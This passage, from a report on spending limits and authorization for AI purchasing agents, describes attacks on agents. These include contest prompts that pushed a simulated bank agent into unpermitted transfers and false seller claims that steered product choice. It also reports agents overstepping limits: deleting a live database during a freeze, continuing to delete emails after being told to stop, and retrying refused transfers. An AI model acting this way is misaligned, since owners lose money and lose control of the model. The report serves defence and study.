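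Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse, but its demonstration project for agents was still only planned in November. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "Super Intelligence" and means AI), still invites comments. The project is to produce a practice guide with working examples.

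### A $3,800 invoice and a $50,000 proposal

Blackburn and colleagues, executives at the identity company ChainIT, describe a protocol that ties each payment to a company's current record of who may approve what. In their example, Acme Corp's governing body authorizes the finance director, Jane, to approve payments, and Jane passes a small part of that authority to a purchasing agent.

| Limit | What it covers |
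|---|---|
| $100,000 per payment | Vendor payments that Jane may approve |
| $25,000 per payment | The amount above which Jane needs a second approver |
| $5,000 per payment | Payments the agent may make alone, in US dollars and to approved cloud-services vendors |
| $25,000 per month | The total of the payments the agent makes alone |

The agent may not pass its authority on. It may prepare larger payments, or payments to new vendors, and send them to people for a decision. When a $3,800 invoice arrives from an established vendor, it can handle the payment without a person:

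1. The agent drafts the payment. The software computes a digest, or hash, of the details, including the amount, the payee and the destination account.
2. Fixed rules check the payment against the agent's limits and Acme's current records.
3. A ledger reserves $3,800 of the agent's monthly allowance.
4. The system issues a credential for this one payment, which expires within seconds or minutes.
5. The software that connects to the payment network recomputes the digest from the actual instruction. If the two match, it uses up the credential and sends the money.

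The agent never holds Acme's bank login. A thief who copied the one-time credential would also need the agent's session key to use it, and could then make only the same $3,800 payment to the same account.

The reservation prevents overspending when the agent proposes several payments at once. Later in the example, the agent has $5,000 of its monthly allowance left and proposes two $4,000 payments at the same time. If the system only checked the balance, it would approve both and the agent would spend $8,000. The ledger handles the requests one at a time, so the first reserves $4,000 and the second fails because only $1,000 remains.

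The agent then prepares a $50,000 payment to a new vendor, which is ten times its single-payment limit and twice its monthly limit. Jane and a second approver must both approve the same digest. The system then rechecks the company's rules and records before issuing a one-time credential. If someone changes the vendor's bank account after the first approval, the digest changes and both people have to start over.

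That approval doesn't change the agent's standing grant. Jane and the second approver used their own authority for one payment, and the agent's next proposal is subject to the same $5,000 and $25,000 limits. If an approval also raised the agent's limit, a fraudster would need to deceive Jane only once to get the higher limit for every later payment. The fixed ceilings in Zhang and Zhang's model also prevent this. Approvers must also have the authority to approve the payment, so an office assistant's approval of the $50,000 wouldn't count, however carefully the assistant reviewed the payment.

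The record of Jane's grant is permanent, but the grant itself may end. If Acme removes Jane's authority on Monday, the record is still genuine on Tuesday, so the system has to check Acme's current records before it pays. For routine payments, it may rely on a saved status report if

current time − time of the report ≤ min(L_risk, L_policy),

where L_risk is the age limit for payments of that risk and L_policy is the age limit in the company's policy. If these are five and ten minutes, a six-minute-old report is too old. A high-risk payment, for example to a new payee, needs a live check. For routine payments, a cancelled grant could therefore keep working for up to five minutes.

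The digest would be useful to the workshop's owner because AP2's payee field doesn't include a bank account number. But it detects only later changes, so if the false account was already on the invoice, Jane would approve it and every check would pass. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that an authorised person can still be deceived.

The paper also lists ten conditions that must hold before a payment is made, including identity, authority, evidence and approvals. None is a test of how well the agent makes purchases. A company could presumably add a test result as evidence, but the paper's examples of evidence are things like sanctions checks and vendor status.

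### One budget for the whole tree

Jane's ban on delegating authority is the simplest way to control sub-agents. If the owner does allow delegation, capping each sub-agent at its parent's limit doesn't cap their total spending. Suppose the purchasing agent has $2,500 a month and gives four helpers $2,500 each. No helper has a higher limit than its parent, but together the five agents can spend $12,500 a month. If every agent hired three others until the tree was five levels deep, the 121 agents would have a combined limit of $302,500 a month. A macaroon restricted to $150 has the same weakness, because the token doesn't keep a running total.

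*AESP*, the payment protocol discussed earlier, solves this with a shared budget. Agents form a tree with the owner at the top and, by default, a maximum depth of five. Each agent can pass on only abilities it has itself. The protocol reserves a sub-agent's budget out of what its parent has left, and it charges everything the sub-agent spends to the parent as well. The rule that results is

spending by an agent + spending by everyone below it ≤ that agent's budget.

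At the workshop, the purchasing agent might set aside $400 of its $2,500 for the freight agent, which leaves $2,100 for its own orders. The freight agent might then set aside $100 of its $400 for the insurance agent. When the insurance agent pays a $60 premium, the payment counts against all three budgets. Presumably the $60 comes out of the amounts already set aside, since otherwise the purchasing agent would lose the same $60 twice. The agents' total spending can't exceed $2,500, however many agents are added.

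This arrangement is inconvenient. While the $400 is reserved, the purchasing agent can't spend it on hinges, even in a month with no deliveries. The owner also has to sign a certificate and a policy for every sub-agent, which is reasonable for a freight agent the workshop keeps for a year but tedious if the purchasing agent creates a new helper for every order. A sub-agent's request to exceed its limits goes to the owner, and the parent agent can't approve it.

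The shared budget doesn't enforce the parent's limit on single payments. Two helpers with a $200 limit each could split a $400 invoice and stay within the total. Budgets in different digital currencies are also separate. An agent with a budget of 2,500 units in each of two dollar-backed tokens could spend the equivalent of $5,000, because the protocol doesn't convert between them.

### Test results don't pass to sub-agents

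The budget tree limits how much money a bad freight agent can lose, but it doesn't make the agent more reliable. Suppose the purchasing agent earned a $2,000 limit by completing 5,990 trials of every skill without a failure, and then hires an untested freight agent. With no trials, the upper bound on the freight agent's failure rate is 100%, so by the formula used earlier, an owner who tolerates an expected loss of $1 per payment should let it spend at most $1 at a time. The purchasing agent's trials don't change this, because they are evidence about a different agent doing a different job.

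The purchasing agent's test results may not apply to the freight agent, even if both run the same model. The purchasing agent writes the freight agent's instructions and may omit something the owner cares about. Settings can also affect performance, as GLM 5.2's uneven record with fraudulent suppliers suggested. For these reasons, Zhang and Zhang treat a new sub-agent as a change that can end a grant of authority.

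The purchasing agent can make up for some missing evidence about the freight agent by checking its work. As with human review, the result depends on c, the share of mistakes that the purchasing agent catches before payment. The owner can measure c by planting bad bookings. If the purchasing agent catches all 299 planted bookings, it probably misses no more than 1%. Even if every booking the freight agent made were wrong, about 1% would get through, which supports a $100 limit. If the freight agent also completes 59 trials without a mistake, its failure rate is probably no more than about 5%. Multiplying the two bounds gives 0.05%, which supports a $2,000 limit after 358 trials instead of 5,990.

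That last figure is probably too favourable, because if both agents run on the same model, they may both misread "tail-lift required". The owner should plant bookings that the freight agent actually got wrong, or use a different model for the checks.

In longer chains, instructions can also change along the way. If each of five handovers preserves the owner's wishes 98% of the time, and the failures are independent, the last agent receives the right instructions only about 90% of the time. An insurance agent that hasn't been told the load is cheap board might buy $90 of cover the load doesn't need. The payment would be allowed because it is within every limit in the chain, even though the owner didn't want it.

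### How one agent might judge another

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes that whoever delegates a task should state which certifications an agent needs to take it. Agents would bid for tasks, and the delegator would check their skills through digital certificates. An agent's reputation could be a collection of signed credentials for particular skills rather than one overall score. Low-trust agents would face caps on transaction value and compulsory oversight. Of the designs in this section, this one comes closest to tying authority to verified competence, but it also accepts reputation from past work, which an agent can build by taking only easy jobs.

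They also separate the ability to do a job from the ability to judge who else can do it. The purchasing agent may be excellent at buying hinges but unable to recognise a good carrier. They would therefore use "meta-permissions" to control which permissions an agent may give to others. The workshop's agent might be allowed to give a freight agent $150 for a delivery but not the right to hire anyone else. If the workshop's agent isn't qualified to judge freight agents, an outside verifier would have to approve the transfer of authority.

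The same distinction affects supervision. If agent A hires B and B hires C, A often can't observe C, perhaps because B doesn't want to reveal its suppliers. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that B should monitor C and send A signed reports. A would then judge B's ability to monitor C, and a trusted third party could certify B's monitoring. At the workshop, this means measuring c. The signature shows only that B wrote the report, so without an independent check, A could be relying on a report that makes C's work look better than it is.

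They also propose delegating only work whose result someone can check, and dividing a task further when that isn't possible. For example, the owner can check "Book the cheapest of these three carriers that delivers by Friday" by comparing the booking with the quotes, whereas "Find a reliable carrier" is hard to check. If an agent's reputation suddenly drops or its behaviour looks suspicious, the system should cancel active permissions all along the chain. They accept that all this may cost more than it saves on short, predictable tasks of little importance, such as when an outside verifier is hired to check the shipping of a $12 parcel.

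*AESP* describes itself as a working version of many of these ideas, but it matches them least closely on competence. For trust and reputation, it uses identity certificates signed by the owner and a limit on the depth of the delegation tree. These establish who owns an agent and how far down the tree it sits, but provide no evidence that it can do the job.

None of the three designs has published evidence that it works in use. *Intelligent AI Delegation* is a conceptual framework, and Blackburn and colleagues report no test results. AESP's code passes 208 software tests, which check that its functions behave as written. A planned experiment would send 1,000 unauthorised and 500 legitimate requests through the protocol. The goal is to block at least 90% of the unauthorised requests while stopping or escalating no more than 5% of the legitimate ones. These requests would test the limits of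 individual agents, not the budget tree, and would not show whether a parent agent can tell a good sub-agent from a bad one.

Until someone tests that, the workshop can use a freight agent without giving it any money. The freight agent finds quotes, and the purchasing agent checks the carrier and pays. The purchasing agent would still need a test on freight quotes, but the owner would have only one agent's spending to control.

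## Checks at the moment of payment and what they miss

A limit protects the workshop only if software compares each payment with it before the money leaves, whether one agent pays or five do. This comparison, called the policy check, is good at stopping payments the owner hasn't permitted but much less effective against unwanted purchases, because these can satisfy every limit the owner has set.

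### From request to decision

Suppose the workshop's agent is at tier 2 and wants to pay the hinge supplier $180. The check works like this:

1. The model calls a payment tool, which sends a request to software outside the model. The model has no bank login or signing key, so it can't pay any other way.
2. The software reads the payee and the amount from the seller's signed order.
3. It compares them with the owner's grant.
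4. If everything fits, it reserves the amount from the budget and sends the payment. If not, it stops the payment or asks the owner.
5. It records the result, so the next check starts from the right total.

The second step fails if the software relies on the agent's description of the order. The payment service in *TrustBound* (2026) takes its facts only from the signed checkout, so it rejects a $200 order that arrives with separate data giving the price as $1.

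In the third step, a payment of x dollars to payee p at time t passes if

p is on the supplier list, x ≤ $200, S + x ≤ $2,500, and t is before the expiry date,

where S is what the agent has already spent or reserved this month. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends applying the rules that block an action first and the rules that allow it second, then sending whatever is left to a person. At the workshop, that might give these results:

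| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $180 to a listed supplier, with $1,900 already spent | The payment goes through | It fits every limit |
| $240 to the same supplier | The owner decides | It is above $200 |
| $180 to the same supplier, with $2,400 already spent | The owner decides | The month's total would reach $2,580 |
| $90 to a supplier the owner has barred | The payment stops | A blocking rule applies at any amount |
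| $180 a day after the grant expires | The payment stops | The agent has no current authority |

Fireblocks, which provides accounts for digital currency, offers a check of this kind. The agent never holds the keys to the money and must ask Fireblocks to sign each payment. The customer can cap single payments and hourly or daily totals, list the permitted recipients, and require a person's approval above a chosen amount. Fireblocks also advises keeping only a small working balance in the agent's account, because the balance is the most a thief could take. These rules limit amounts and recipients, but they don't test whether the agent is good at buying.

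### Why a limit in the prompt is weaker

If a $200 limit is written only in the agent's instructions, a capable model will usually follow it, but nothing enforces it. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes an incident from July 2025 in which an agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. The agent had acknowledged the instruction to leave the database alone, but no software enforced it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts a case in which a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and kept going when she told it to stop.

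Everything else the model reads, including text from sellers, can also affect whether it follows a written limit. A policy check doesn't take the conversation as input, so no argument in it can change the result.

Telling the agent its limits is still useful. *Agent Contracts* (2026) combines "soft" enforcement, which shows the agent its remaining budget, with "hard" enforcement by an external monitor. An agent told that it has $100 left can choose a smaller box of screws instead of proposing an order that the check would block.

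An external rule can be faulty too. An early version of *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, accepted negative amounts when one agent gave part of its budget to another, so an agent could increase its own budget by handing over minus $100. The same version let agents continue after their dollar budget had run out. The next version fixed both faults. *Bounded Loops*, which found an enforcement defect in its own software, suggests asking which test would fail if someone deleted the enforcement. If no test would fail, the tests don't show whether the limit works.

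### Keeping the running total right

A correct limit on total spending can still fail when requests arrive together. If the software reads the total for each request before recording any of them, they can all pass, as in the example of Acme's two $4,000 payments.

*Token Budgets* (2026) reproduced this fault with budgets for model use. Three sub-agents, each about to use 23 units, checked a shared cap of 60 at the same time. In all 30 runs, all three passed the check and used 69 units in total. When the software locked the total and reserved the units before the work began, none of 30 runs exceeded the cap. The same fix works for purchases. The check and the reservation must be atomic, meaning that no other request can come between them.

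Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues' security analysis of AP2, *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), rates the reuse of a mandate as more severe when several agents can present it at once than when a single agent reuses it. Its security requirements include keeping repeated payments under one mandate within that mandate's cumulative limits.

Agents can also overspend when two servers keep separate copies of the budget total. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes two servers that lose contact when one unit of budget remains. Each has a record of one available unit, so each approves a payment. After they reconnect, the shared total may be zero, which looks correct even though the agents have spent two units. Giving each server its own share of the budget prevents this, but an idle server may then hold money that the other needs.

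Lost replies are harder to handle. If the bank doesn't answer a $180 payment request, it may never have received the request, or it may have paid and its reply is late. Releasing the $180 is safe only in the first case, and the software can't determine which case it is in by waiting. It therefore has to keep the money reserved until the bank confirms that it did not pay.

The reservation also has to cover the most the seller can charge. Some payment providers let a charge exceed the approved amount by a tolerance, and *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) requires the software to include that tolerance in the reservation. With a 10% tolerance, a $180 order needs a reservation of $198.

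### The APort Vault experiment

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) is a benchmark that compares payment agents with and without a policy check, using attempts people wrote for a public contest. The contest ran from March to August 2026 and offered $6,500 in prizes for getting an AI agent at a simulated bank to break its payment rules. Contestants made 4,371 usable attempts in 1,128 sessions. In most attempts, they claimed some kind of authority or simply asked for a transfer.

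Uchibeke replayed the attempts against 14 models from eight labs, with and without the check. Some replays contained only the contestant's last message and others the whole conversation. In total, 225,964 evaluations finished. Each attempt belonged to one of five policy levels:

| Level | What the rules allow | Evaluations without the check in which the model requested a payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to $50,000, to anyone | 10.9% |
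| 2 | Up to $2,500, to three listed recipients | 3.0% |
| 3 | Up to $500, to one listed recipient, with a daily cap | 0.1% |
| 4 | Up to $1,000, to one listed recipient, with caps and audit codes | 79.4% |
| 5 | No payments | 25.3% |

Levels 2 to 4 are the most informative because they permit some recipients and forbid others. At these levels, 140 of 76,842 evaluations without the check ended in an unpermitted payment, compared with none of 69,297 with it. Successful payments still occurred in 25,370 of the evaluations with the check. It denied 187 of the 25,640 transfers the models requested, 148 of them because the recipient wasn't on the list.

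The 69,297 trials produced zero failures, but they were far from independent, because they came from only 790 contest sessions, replayed many times. Counting sessions gives the upper bound on the failure rate that Uchibeke quotes, 3/790, or 0.38% per session. Independent trials would have put it at about 0.004%. The difference matters because all 140 unpermitted payments came from just 24 sessions, and a single session produced 67 of them.

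Uchibeke founded the company that makes the tested check, and designed, ran and analysed the benchmark. However, the count of unpermitted payments comes from records of executed transfers, and most of the data is public, so others can verify it. A larger limitation is that the count should be zero whenever the software correctly compares payments with a list of recipients. At Level 5, the rules allowed no payments, so working software was certain to produce a zero. The result confirms that the software followed its rules in a simulated bank. As Uchibeke acknowledges, it doesn't cover a badly written rule or a payment route that bypasses the check.

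Without the check, 111 of the 113 unpermitted payments in the whole-conversation replays at Level 2 came from one group of 103 attempts, in which the conversation falsely suggested that the bank had already verified the recipient. Seven of the 14 models made these payments. With the check in place, the false claim made no difference because the recipient still wasn't on the list.

Five models made no unpermitted payments at Levels 2 to 4 even without the check. Uchibeke argues that choosing one of them still isn't enough, because contestants competing for a small prize don't represent the worst an attacker could do. The check also takes little time. In an earlier measurement it took a median of 53 milliseconds, while the median evaluation in the benchmark took between 8 and 67 seconds, depending on the model and type of replay.

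The benchmark contains no ordinary payment requests, so it can't measure how often the check would block a payment the principal wanted. The check also used no evidence of the agent's competence and applied the same limits to all 14 models.

### Why a request is not a failure

The 79.4% request rate at Level 4 includes requests that the agent's instructions allowed, so it isn't a failure rate. The instructions at that level told the agent to process documented transfers to one approved recipient, and the bank's records showed earlier transfers to the same address. Of the 34,972 Level 4 evaluations without the check, 27,757 contained a request and only 25 ended in an unpermitted payment.

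The other payments can't all be called legitimate either, because they followed messages from people trying to beat the bank's rules, and nobody examined whether each payment had a proper purpose. At the workshop, an outsider might persuade the agent to order forty boxes of hinges from its usual supplier in payments of $180. Because the supplier is on the list and each payment is small enough, the check would allow 13 payments, spending $2,340 of the owner's money on unwanted hinges, before the monthly limit blocked the next one.

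### Purchases that a seller has steered

A dishonest seller has more to gain from an unwanted purchase than an outsider does. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) warned early in the year that AP2's signatures don't make the information behind a mandate trustworthy. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) cites a larger study from that September as evidence that a seller's text can steer the choice behind a valid AP2 transaction.

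In that study, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran AP2's own sample shopping agent and changed only what sellers wrote about their products. They measured three effects on the small Gemini models that the sample uses or is due to move to:

| What the seller's text changed | Success rate | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Whose payment details the agent looked up | 90% of 50 trials | Tying each lookup to the user who is logged in |
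| The items, price or payee in the cart | 56% of 50 trials | Comparing the cart with the product listing |
| Which product the agent chose | 73.3% of 90 trials | Asking the user about the extra cost |

In the last case, the seller makes a false factual claim, for example that the cheaper product is no longer available and a more expensive one has replaced it. The text contains no instruction, so what a model has learned about ignoring planted instructions doesn't apply. The agent then buys a real product at its displayed price. The checks that compared the cart with the listing and the payee with the seller blocked none of 68 steered carts.

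AP2's spending limits do stop cruder tricks. When Louck and colleagues applied them to the results from 27 models, a list of allowed payees rejected all 634 payments redirected to someone else, and a cap at the requested price rejected all 534 inflated ones. But the sample agent for users who are present sets no such limits, and AP2's software treats an empty list of limits as satisfied.

A false claim steered the choices of 17 Google models between 23.3% and 73.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for GPT-5.5 and only 1.2% for Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 tended to check availability with the seller, suggest another product, or decline to recommend the expensive one. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so these rates are weak evidence about current products.

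Louck and colleagues argue that a purchaser can't specify or verify this resistance, because neither price nor vendor predicts it. But their benchmark suggests that purchasers can verify it, since anyone can run it on the model they plan to use. A $200 limit applies equally to Opus 5 and the weakest Gemini model, whereas a skill test would show the difference between them and could justify different tiers.

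The test has to present the text as a seller would. When Louck and colleagues pasted their strongest false claim into Google's consumer assistant, it recommended the cheaper product in all eight trials. When the assistant retrieved the same claim from a web page, it recommended the expensive product in all 12 trials, compared with none of 12 when the page lacked the claim.

The proposed remedy is to ask the user whenever the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest product that meets the request. This rule flagged all 68 steered carts. It also triggered needless questions in all 16 honest purchases where the customer wanted the better product and had stated no budget. It triggered none in eight similar purchases with a stated budget, because the budget counted as permission to spend that much.

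Louck and colleagues say that stating a budget removes the needless questions without weakening the protection. That seems true only when the budget is tight. If the workshop's $200 limit counts as permission, a seller can move the agent from $120 hinges to $190 hinges without triggering a question. The owner would do better to set a separate threshold for the price difference, such as $20. Even that rule would miss a bad product that is also the cheapest.

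### Free accounts that add authority

A spending check covers the money an agent pays out, but a purchase can also give the agent new authority. Zhu and Wang give the example of an agent that is allowed only one active worker, meaning another agent acting for it. The agent registers four free workers under four different names. It is within any budget because it has spent nothing, but it now has four times the permitted number of workers.

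The same can happen with a paid order. In another of their cases, a task allows $20 for a computer with read-only access. The order, payment and delivery are all correct, but the provider returns a login with administrator rights. A check that covers only the transaction can't distinguish this delivery from a harmless one, because the records are identical. Even after a refund, the agent may still have a working login.

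At the workshop, the agent might open a free trade account with a supplier that offers $3,000 of credit. No payment takes place, so the bank has nothing to check. The agent can then order $3,000 of board, and the owner finds out when the invoice arrives.

Zhu and Wang propose separating receiving something from being allowed to use it. New accounts and logins first go into storage that the agent can't reach. Software then checks the provider's records to see what they permit, and releases them only if the agent's total authority would stay within the owner's grant. Several names under the same control count together, and a refunded login counts until someone disables it.

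In a test with 60 constructed cases, Zhu and Wang's software accepted all 20 harmless ones and rejected all 40 harmful ones. Each of six simpler checks, which used less of the evidence, accepted all 60. Zhu and Wang designed the cases to expose this gap, so the results don't show how often it occurs in practice. The method fails if the provider sends the login straight to the agent's inbox. A small firm could use a blunter rule that forbids the agent to open an account or accept credit, even for free, without the owner's approval.

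### Many small payments

An agent that can't make one large payment may be able to make many small ones. The usual safeguard is to limit total spending over a period. But if the workshop's $2,500 limit resets on the first of each month, the agent can spend $2,500 on the 31st and another $2,500 the next day. A limit on spending in any 30 consecutive days prevents that. Adding a daily cap of $400 would limit the loss over two days to $800, which gives the owner time to notice.

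Splitting an order to avoid approval needs a different rule. Instead of looking at each payment alone, the check can ask the owner whenever

x + (payments to the same supplier in the past seven days) > $200.

Two $120 payments for a single $240 order would then trigger a question, but so would two legitimate orders in the same week, and the owner has to decide whether the extra interruptions are worthwhile.

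A refusal should also cover later attempts at the same purchase. At Level 5 of Uchibeke's benchmark, models often tried again after a refusal, so the check denied 9,385 transfers in 4,960 evaluations. If the owner rejects a $240 order, the software should not let the agent buy the same goods in two smaller orders.

Repeat charges and charges above the listed price accounted for most of the successful traps in Chen and colleagues' tests, and both can stay under all these limits. To catch them without relying on the model, the check can allow only one payment per order number and compare each charge with the listed price. It has to permit a retry when the bank confirms that the first payment failed.

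None of these rules makes the agent choose better purchases. A spending limit, for example, blocks useful purchases as well as wasteful ones. *APEX* (2026) reports that a spending policy cut an agent's total spending by 27.3%, or $150, in an experiment with paid online services, but only 52.8% of requests succeeded because the policy refused those that would have exceeded the budget.

### When the owner stops reading

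Many of these remedies end by asking the owner for approval, and each request makes careless approval more likely. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that work on users' files. Problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request told them too little to judge the action.

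Yan measured how well people catch purchases they didn't ask for. The study had 113 participants from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, of which seven went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or rejected every action. In a second group, a model handled the routine actions and passed on the rest. Members of a third group wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for types of action such as spending money. Two of the seven actions were unrequested purchases, and many participants approved them:

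| Unrequested purchase | Asked about every action | Model screened first | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35.3%) | 22 of 44 (50.0%) | 19 of 31 (61.3%) |
| $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32.4%) | 17 of 44 (38.6%) | 19 of 31 (61.3%) |

The group that answered the most questions approved the fewest of these purchases, the opposite of what we would expect from fatigue. But the study took about 11 minutes, too short to show what happens after six months of approvals. The groups also differed in other ways besides the number of questions. The third group saw a purchase only if their own rule was "ask", but they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came to them.

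Nobody in the study was spending their own money, so the workshop's owner might be stricter. Even so, about a third of the most careful group approved a purchase they had not requested. Step-up approval prevents some unwanted payments, but a principal who treats it as a complete safeguard will set the limits too high.

One response to fatigue is to ask less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that its coding agent asked 84% fewer questions when it could act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where mistakes do limited damage. A payment can't happen inside a sandbox, but a small prepaid balance and a short list of suppliers limit the damage in a similar way. The owner could also approve a shopping list once a week. The policy check would then have to compare each order with the list, because prices and stock can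 change after the owner approves it.

Letting a second model make the decisions would also spare the owner from making them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that this is often the only alternative to user approval in commercial agents, and that users may have little control over it. A false claim that misleads the first model may also mislead the second.

Better questions would help too. "Approve $190 to the hinge supplier?" gives the owner no reason to hesitate. "This box costs $70 more than another that fits your request, and the seller says the cheaper one is discontinued" shows the owner what to check. To keep reviewers attentive, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests adding deliberate friction, rotating people between tasks, and monitoring for low-quality approvals. At the workshop, the owner might have to type in the amount of any payment over $1,000,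 and could take turns approving payments with the bookkeeper.

Promoting an agent when it passes skill tests can also reduce how often it has to ask the owner for approval. Suppose 40 of the workshop's 50 monthly payments are under $200, nine are between $200 and $2,000, and one is larger. If all go to listed suppliers, the owner has to approve ten payments a month from an agent at tier 2, but only one from an agent that has passed the tests for tier 3. This leaves the owner more time to examine the $4,000 delivery of board.

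## Who bears the loss and who certifies the agent

The US rules on who bears the loss when a bad payment gets past every check were written before software agents could shop. They depend mostly on how the customer paid and whether the customer gave the agent a login, not on how good the agent is at buying.

### Three disputes over hinges

Suppose the workshop's agent is at tier 2, where it may pay listed suppliers up to $200 at a time, and it makes three bad purchases in a month. It spends $900 on hinges in one payment. It spends $190 on standard hinges when the owner wanted soft-close ones. It spends another $190 on hinges because the seller falsely claimed that a suitable $120 model was discontinued.

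Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, an analysis by a US law firm, describes three sets of rules:

- Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. If a consumer gives an agent the login, the law presumes that the consumer authorised its payments, including those outside the limits the consumer had in mind.
- The Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z cover consumer credit cards. A payment counts as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when the principal's conduct gives outsiders good reason to think the agent may act, so it arguably covers an agent that exceeds its limit.
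- Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, covers business payment orders and wire transfers. The bank and the customer agree on a security procedure, such as a password and a code. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally bears the loss even from an unauthorised payment.

Applied to the hinges, these rules probably put the loss here:

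| What the agent did | If the workshop paid by bank transfer | If a consumer paid by credit card |
|---|---|---|
| Spent $900 against a $200 limit | The workshop, unless the bank broke the agreed procedure | The consumer if the agent had apparent authority; otherwise probably the seller |
| Bought the wrong hinges for $190 | The workshop | The consumer, or the seller if the card issuer upholds a dispute |
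| Believed a false claim and spent $190 instead of $120 | The workshop, unless it recovers the money from the seller | The consumer, or the seller if the card issuer upholds a dispute |

Who bears the loss on the $900 order depends largely on where the owner recorded the $200 limit. If it existed only in the agent's software, the bank saw a valid login and had no limit to enforce. But under Article 4A, a bank must also follow a customer's written instructions restricting the payments it may accept. An owner who had given the bank the limit in writing would have a much better claim.

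The wrong hinges are harder to dispute, because the seller delivered what the agent ordered. A consumer can challenge a credit card charge for goods they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. Goodwin expects some people to stretch this right to cover purchases they merely dislike. If the card issuer credits the customer, the merchant bears the loss in practice, and a merchant with too many disputes may lose its card processing. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* that merchants are liable by default for disputed agent purchases, under network rules written for human buyers. A large merchant can shift the risk to the agent's provider by contract, but a small hinge supplier probably can't. Because the workshop is a business, it lacks the consumer's right under Regulation Z and would depend on the supplier's returns policy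 or the card network's dispute process.

The false claim about the discontinued hinges gives the workshop a case against the seller for misrepresentation. But the extra cost is $70, and few owners would sue over that.

Customers in the EU and the UK have more protection. Banks there generally have to refund payments that the customer did not authorise, and the customer's own share is usually at most €50 in the EU or £35 in the UK. A grossly negligent customer can lose this protection, and giving an agent the login might count as gross negligence. UK banks must also reimburse most victims whom a fraudster tricks into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000. That rule covers consumers, charities and businesses with fewer than ten employees, so a UK workshop with twelve would not qualify. The rule was written for cases where a person is deceived, and it is unclear how it applies when a fraudster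 deceives only the agent.

### Claims against the agent's provider

Goodwin regards the division of losses between banks and customers as largely settled in the US. What the agent's provider owes its customer is still an open question. No statute covers it directly, so courts would have to look at what the customer said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

The workshop would have a strong claim over the $900 order because its limit was explicit, but most disputes will concern conditions nobody stated. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every stated requirement but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The traveller can argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition. Providers could prevent some of these disputes by showing customers the seller's terms before every purchase, but that would make the agent less useful.

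A principal probably can't get out of an order by blaming the agent. Cross notes that a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot had acted independently. That chatbot had misinformed a customer, but the workshop would face a similar problem if it told a supplier that the agent had ordered the hinges by itself.

Visa requires any company that lets customers buy through agents to register with the network. The company must verify and authenticate the customer's instruction, enforce controls that match what the customer delegated, and keep records of each transaction. Goodwin's account of these rules includes no test of how well the agent buys.

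Compliance probably protects the provider from Visa's fines, but it doesn't block a customer's claim. That claim rests on the provider's contract with the customer or on the agent having exceeded its authority. A provider could register, authenticate the owner and keep perfect records, and its agent could still misread "soft-close". The records might help the owner prove the mistake.

### Accurate records that settle nothing

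Suppose a customer tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) uses this example to explain why good records may not resolve a dispute. The retailer's record shows an order from the customer's account, the provider's shows the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's shows the charge. All three are accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction.

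This can happen because the customer may have given the agent access to the shop weeks earlier. That permission still works at the checkout, while the instruction not to buy stays inside the provider's system. Luitel lists five things that would close the gap:

1. A verifiable link between the customer's account, the particular agent and the task.
2. Limits for that task alone, which the customer approves before the agent starts.
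3. A shared reference that every company records, so that investigators can match the entries.
4. A check of the limits before each action.
5. Records that reveal any later alteration.

AP2's signed mandates provide some of this, including evidence of the limits the customer approved. But AP2 doesn't specify who bears a loss, how long each company must keep its evidence, or how anyone can retrieve it. If the workshop discovers the wrong hinges eight months after delivery, the seller may have deleted its copy.

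With AP2 in place, the workshop should be able to prove easily that the $900 order exceeded the $200 limit. The dispute over the wrong hinges is harder to settle, because the owner approved a mandate that may list the part number the agent chose. Luitel proposes that the provider keep the customer's original words beside the approved limits, so that an investigator can see whether the agent mistranslated them. That record still wouldn't settle the dispute over the discontinued model, which depends on what the seller's page showed when the agent read it. The workshop's software should therefore save a copy of the page with each order.

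### The AI AGENT Act

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (S. 5051) would require large online platforms to let customers use agents from other companies. Senator Mark Warner introduced the bill in the U.S. Senate on 21 July 2026. It has been referred to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation but has not become law.

The June discussion draft from the U.S. Senate defines a custodial user agent as software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large platform in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". A platform is large if it has more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in a month. Walmart's website would presumably qualify, but the hinge supplier's would not.

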